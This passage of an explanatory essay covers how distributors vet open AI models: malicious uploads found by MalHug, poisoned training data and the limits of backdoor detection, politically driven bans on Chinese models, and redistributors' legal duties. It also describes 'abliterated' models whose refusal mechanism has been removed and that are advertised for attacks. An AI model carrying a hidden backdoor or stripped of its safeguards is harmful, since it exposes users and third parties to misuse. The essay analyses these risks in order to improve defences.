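### Whether they have kept out harmful models

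Ant Group's copy is the only one of the four with a published count of malicious models. MalHug found 91 there, along with nine harmful scripts for loading datasets. These results show that copying a hub also copies its malware and that a company can then find some of it, but they don't show how much MalHug missed.

None of the other three seems to have published a record of models it rejected as dangerous, or to have reported distributing one. A clean record is weak evidence of good review. MalHug's results amount to about one malicious model in 7,700. At that rate, 759 models picked at random would have only about a 10% chance of including even one:

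1 − (1 − 1/7,700)^759 ≈ 0.09

Nvidia, Red Hat and Canonical are also selective. They mostly choose well-known models from well-known developers, who rarely put password stealers in their files. So these collections would probably look clean even if their staff did no security checks, and most of their protection against malicious code may come from this selection.

Selection protects much less against poisoned training data, which can affect famous developers' models too. A company that distributes a few dozen models could run Microsoft's trigger scanner on each and have someone spend a week investigating the results. It could also publish its rejections with reasons, as Debian's reviewers have promised to do. Outsiders could then judge the review by those reasons as well as by whether any serious failures have come to light.

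### Who should have the power to vet

An organisation that decides which models are easy to get has a lot of power over their makers. This would be a particular concern at Hugging Face after its sale to Nvidia, which makes the chips that most large models run on and publishes its own models. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that the hub would remain open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. In the same statement, he described Nvidia as the hub's largest contributor, with more than 500 models, and suggested that the company could help improve safety and model evaluation.

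That help could be valuable, since Nvidia can pay for reviewers and computers that Debian can't afford. But the hub's reviews can favour its owner even if everyone acts honestly. If the hub tested models only on Nvidia's processors, versions made for a competitor's chips might look slow or unreliable, and users would avoid them.

The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Officials are also looking at Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers, and at whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its other products. An inquiry isn't evidence of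 wrongdoing, and Nvidia has promised to keep SchedMD's software open. How it handles that software may be the best available evidence of whether it will keep its similar promise about Hugging Face.

Debian's developers elect their leader every year and can overrule the leader by vote. Changing the project's constitution takes a three-to-one majority, so Debian's promises are harder to abandon than a company's. Unhappy users can also go elsewhere, because anyone may copy the archive and build a rival distribution. Few people could afford to copy Hugging Face's petabytes of weights.

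Debian's system has serious weaknesses as a template for vetting. Its users have no vote unless they become developers. The NEW queue was unpredictable for years, and the project still hasn't decided what to do with AI models. A company would probably have made some decision within a month. Companies could reasonably pay for scanning and testing while several independent curators choose the models, so that a publisher rejected by one curator can try another.

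### Uncensored models

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but its recent record shows how difficult such rules are to apply. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Many of these are called "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the part of the model's internal workings that makes it refuse requests.

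In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Audnai, the account that had published it, kept other unrestricted models online, and other publishers still offered models they described as built for attacks. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and left the rest.

There are sensible arguments for and against publishing models with their safeguards removed. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering ready-made models to everyone was different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, replied that it merely turns a model into an "answering machine". A security researcher testing a company's defences may well need a model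 that doesn't refuse.

An accurately described uncensored model isn't a supply-chain attack, because its users get what they wanted and any harm would fall on other people. Debian's review would do little to keep such models out. The archive has long included password crackers and network scanners, which both criminals and administrators use, and under the DFSG a licence can't forbid particular uses. A distribution could reasonably refuse to package models made for crime, but its reviewers would be making a new kind of judgement and would need a clearer rule than Hugging Face seems to have.

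### Judging a model by its country of origin

Some American politicians want to exclude models based on where their developers are located. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees spent seven months on it and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. Their 12 recommendations, described in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations would need further action to become binding.

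The committees compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying the equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because people adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

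The best security argument for considering a model's origin is that tests can't rule out backdoors. Senator Tom Cotton argued in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, reported by Semafor, that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that auditing gives only "limited assurances". His point about auditing agrees with the research on backdoor detection. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, adds that China is a particular concern because its National Intelligence Law can oblige companies to assist the state.

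Suppose, for example, that 1% of one country's models and 0.1% of another's have a deliberate backdoor, and that a scanner catches 80% of backdoors with no false alarms. About 0.2% of the first country's models that pass would still have a backdoor, compared with 0.02% of the second's. The scan makes both groups safer, but a model from the first country is still about ten times as likely to have a backdoor. In practice, nobody knows the real percentages for any country.

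In their public case for the ban, the committees also mix different problems. They cite a September 2026 advisory in which the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by collecting their answers on a huge scale. This is a serious complaint, but it isn't evidence that the resulting models harm the people who run them. The committees also describe breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning federal contractors from using DeepSeek wouldn't stop criminals from using it. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have stronger evidence than they can publish.

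Origin is also a poor guide to several of the dangers. Anybody can put poisoned documents on the web for an American developer to collect, and the fake Qwen2 models of autumn 2026 had nothing to do with Qwen's developers. A rule based on origin would have to cover derived models too, but publishers omit nearly a third of the links between popular models and their parent models. The committees' proposal for an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, would help document those links with or without the ban.

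Excluding Chinese models would greatly change the existing collections. Both models that Canonical named in its announcement are Chinese, as were three of the four in Red Hat's September 2025 collection. The committees themselves found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative with comparable price and performance. In September 2026, members of Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

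Just Security published a proposal to apply the same tests to every model, American or foreign. The US standards agency, NIST, would write the tests as voluntary guidelines, and government contracts could later make them compulsory, as they did with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information. According to the proposal, no current Chinese model would come close to passing. Applying the same tests to all models would be fairer and would also catch dangerous American ones, but no test can rule out a well-hidden backdoor.

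Avoiding models from a rival state seems sensible for a defence contractor, even without proof of a backdoor. It makes less sense as a rule for an international distribution, since a user in China has similar reasons to distrust an American model. Debian could record where each model and its parent models came from, and let users with special security needs exclude those they don't trust.

### What the law asks of redistributors

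The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts most of the duties on the developer. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The Act's rules for distributors concern complete AI systems, especially high-risk ones, so a project that only passed on someone else's weights would probably have no duty under the Act to test them.

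A redistributor who changes a model could become its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Quantization and nearly all fine-tuning by volunteers use far less.

Open hubs have separate duties as hosts under the EU's Digital Services Act. They must let people report illegal content and give uploaders reasons for removing their work, and they can become liable if they know about illegal content and fail to act quickly. They don't have to check every upload in advance, so a malicious model could lawfully stay online until somebody reported it. The law therefore supports the present system of removal after publication more than review beforehand.

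Anyone who redistributes a model has to follow its licence. Apache 2.0, which many open models use, requires redistributors to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they change. Debian's maintainers already do this for every package.

The United States doesn't seem to have a general federal law that requires redistributors to test models. The most relevant official advice is from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, which in 2024 recommended audits of certain closed models, partly because their abilities indicate what open ones may be able to do later. According to Tom's Hardware, officials have since drafted an executive order that would hold American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. They shelved it over its possible effect on markets and later revived the idea. A large cloud company could insure itself against this liability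 or drop the models, but a volunteer project might have to drop them, however carefully its maintainers had checked them.
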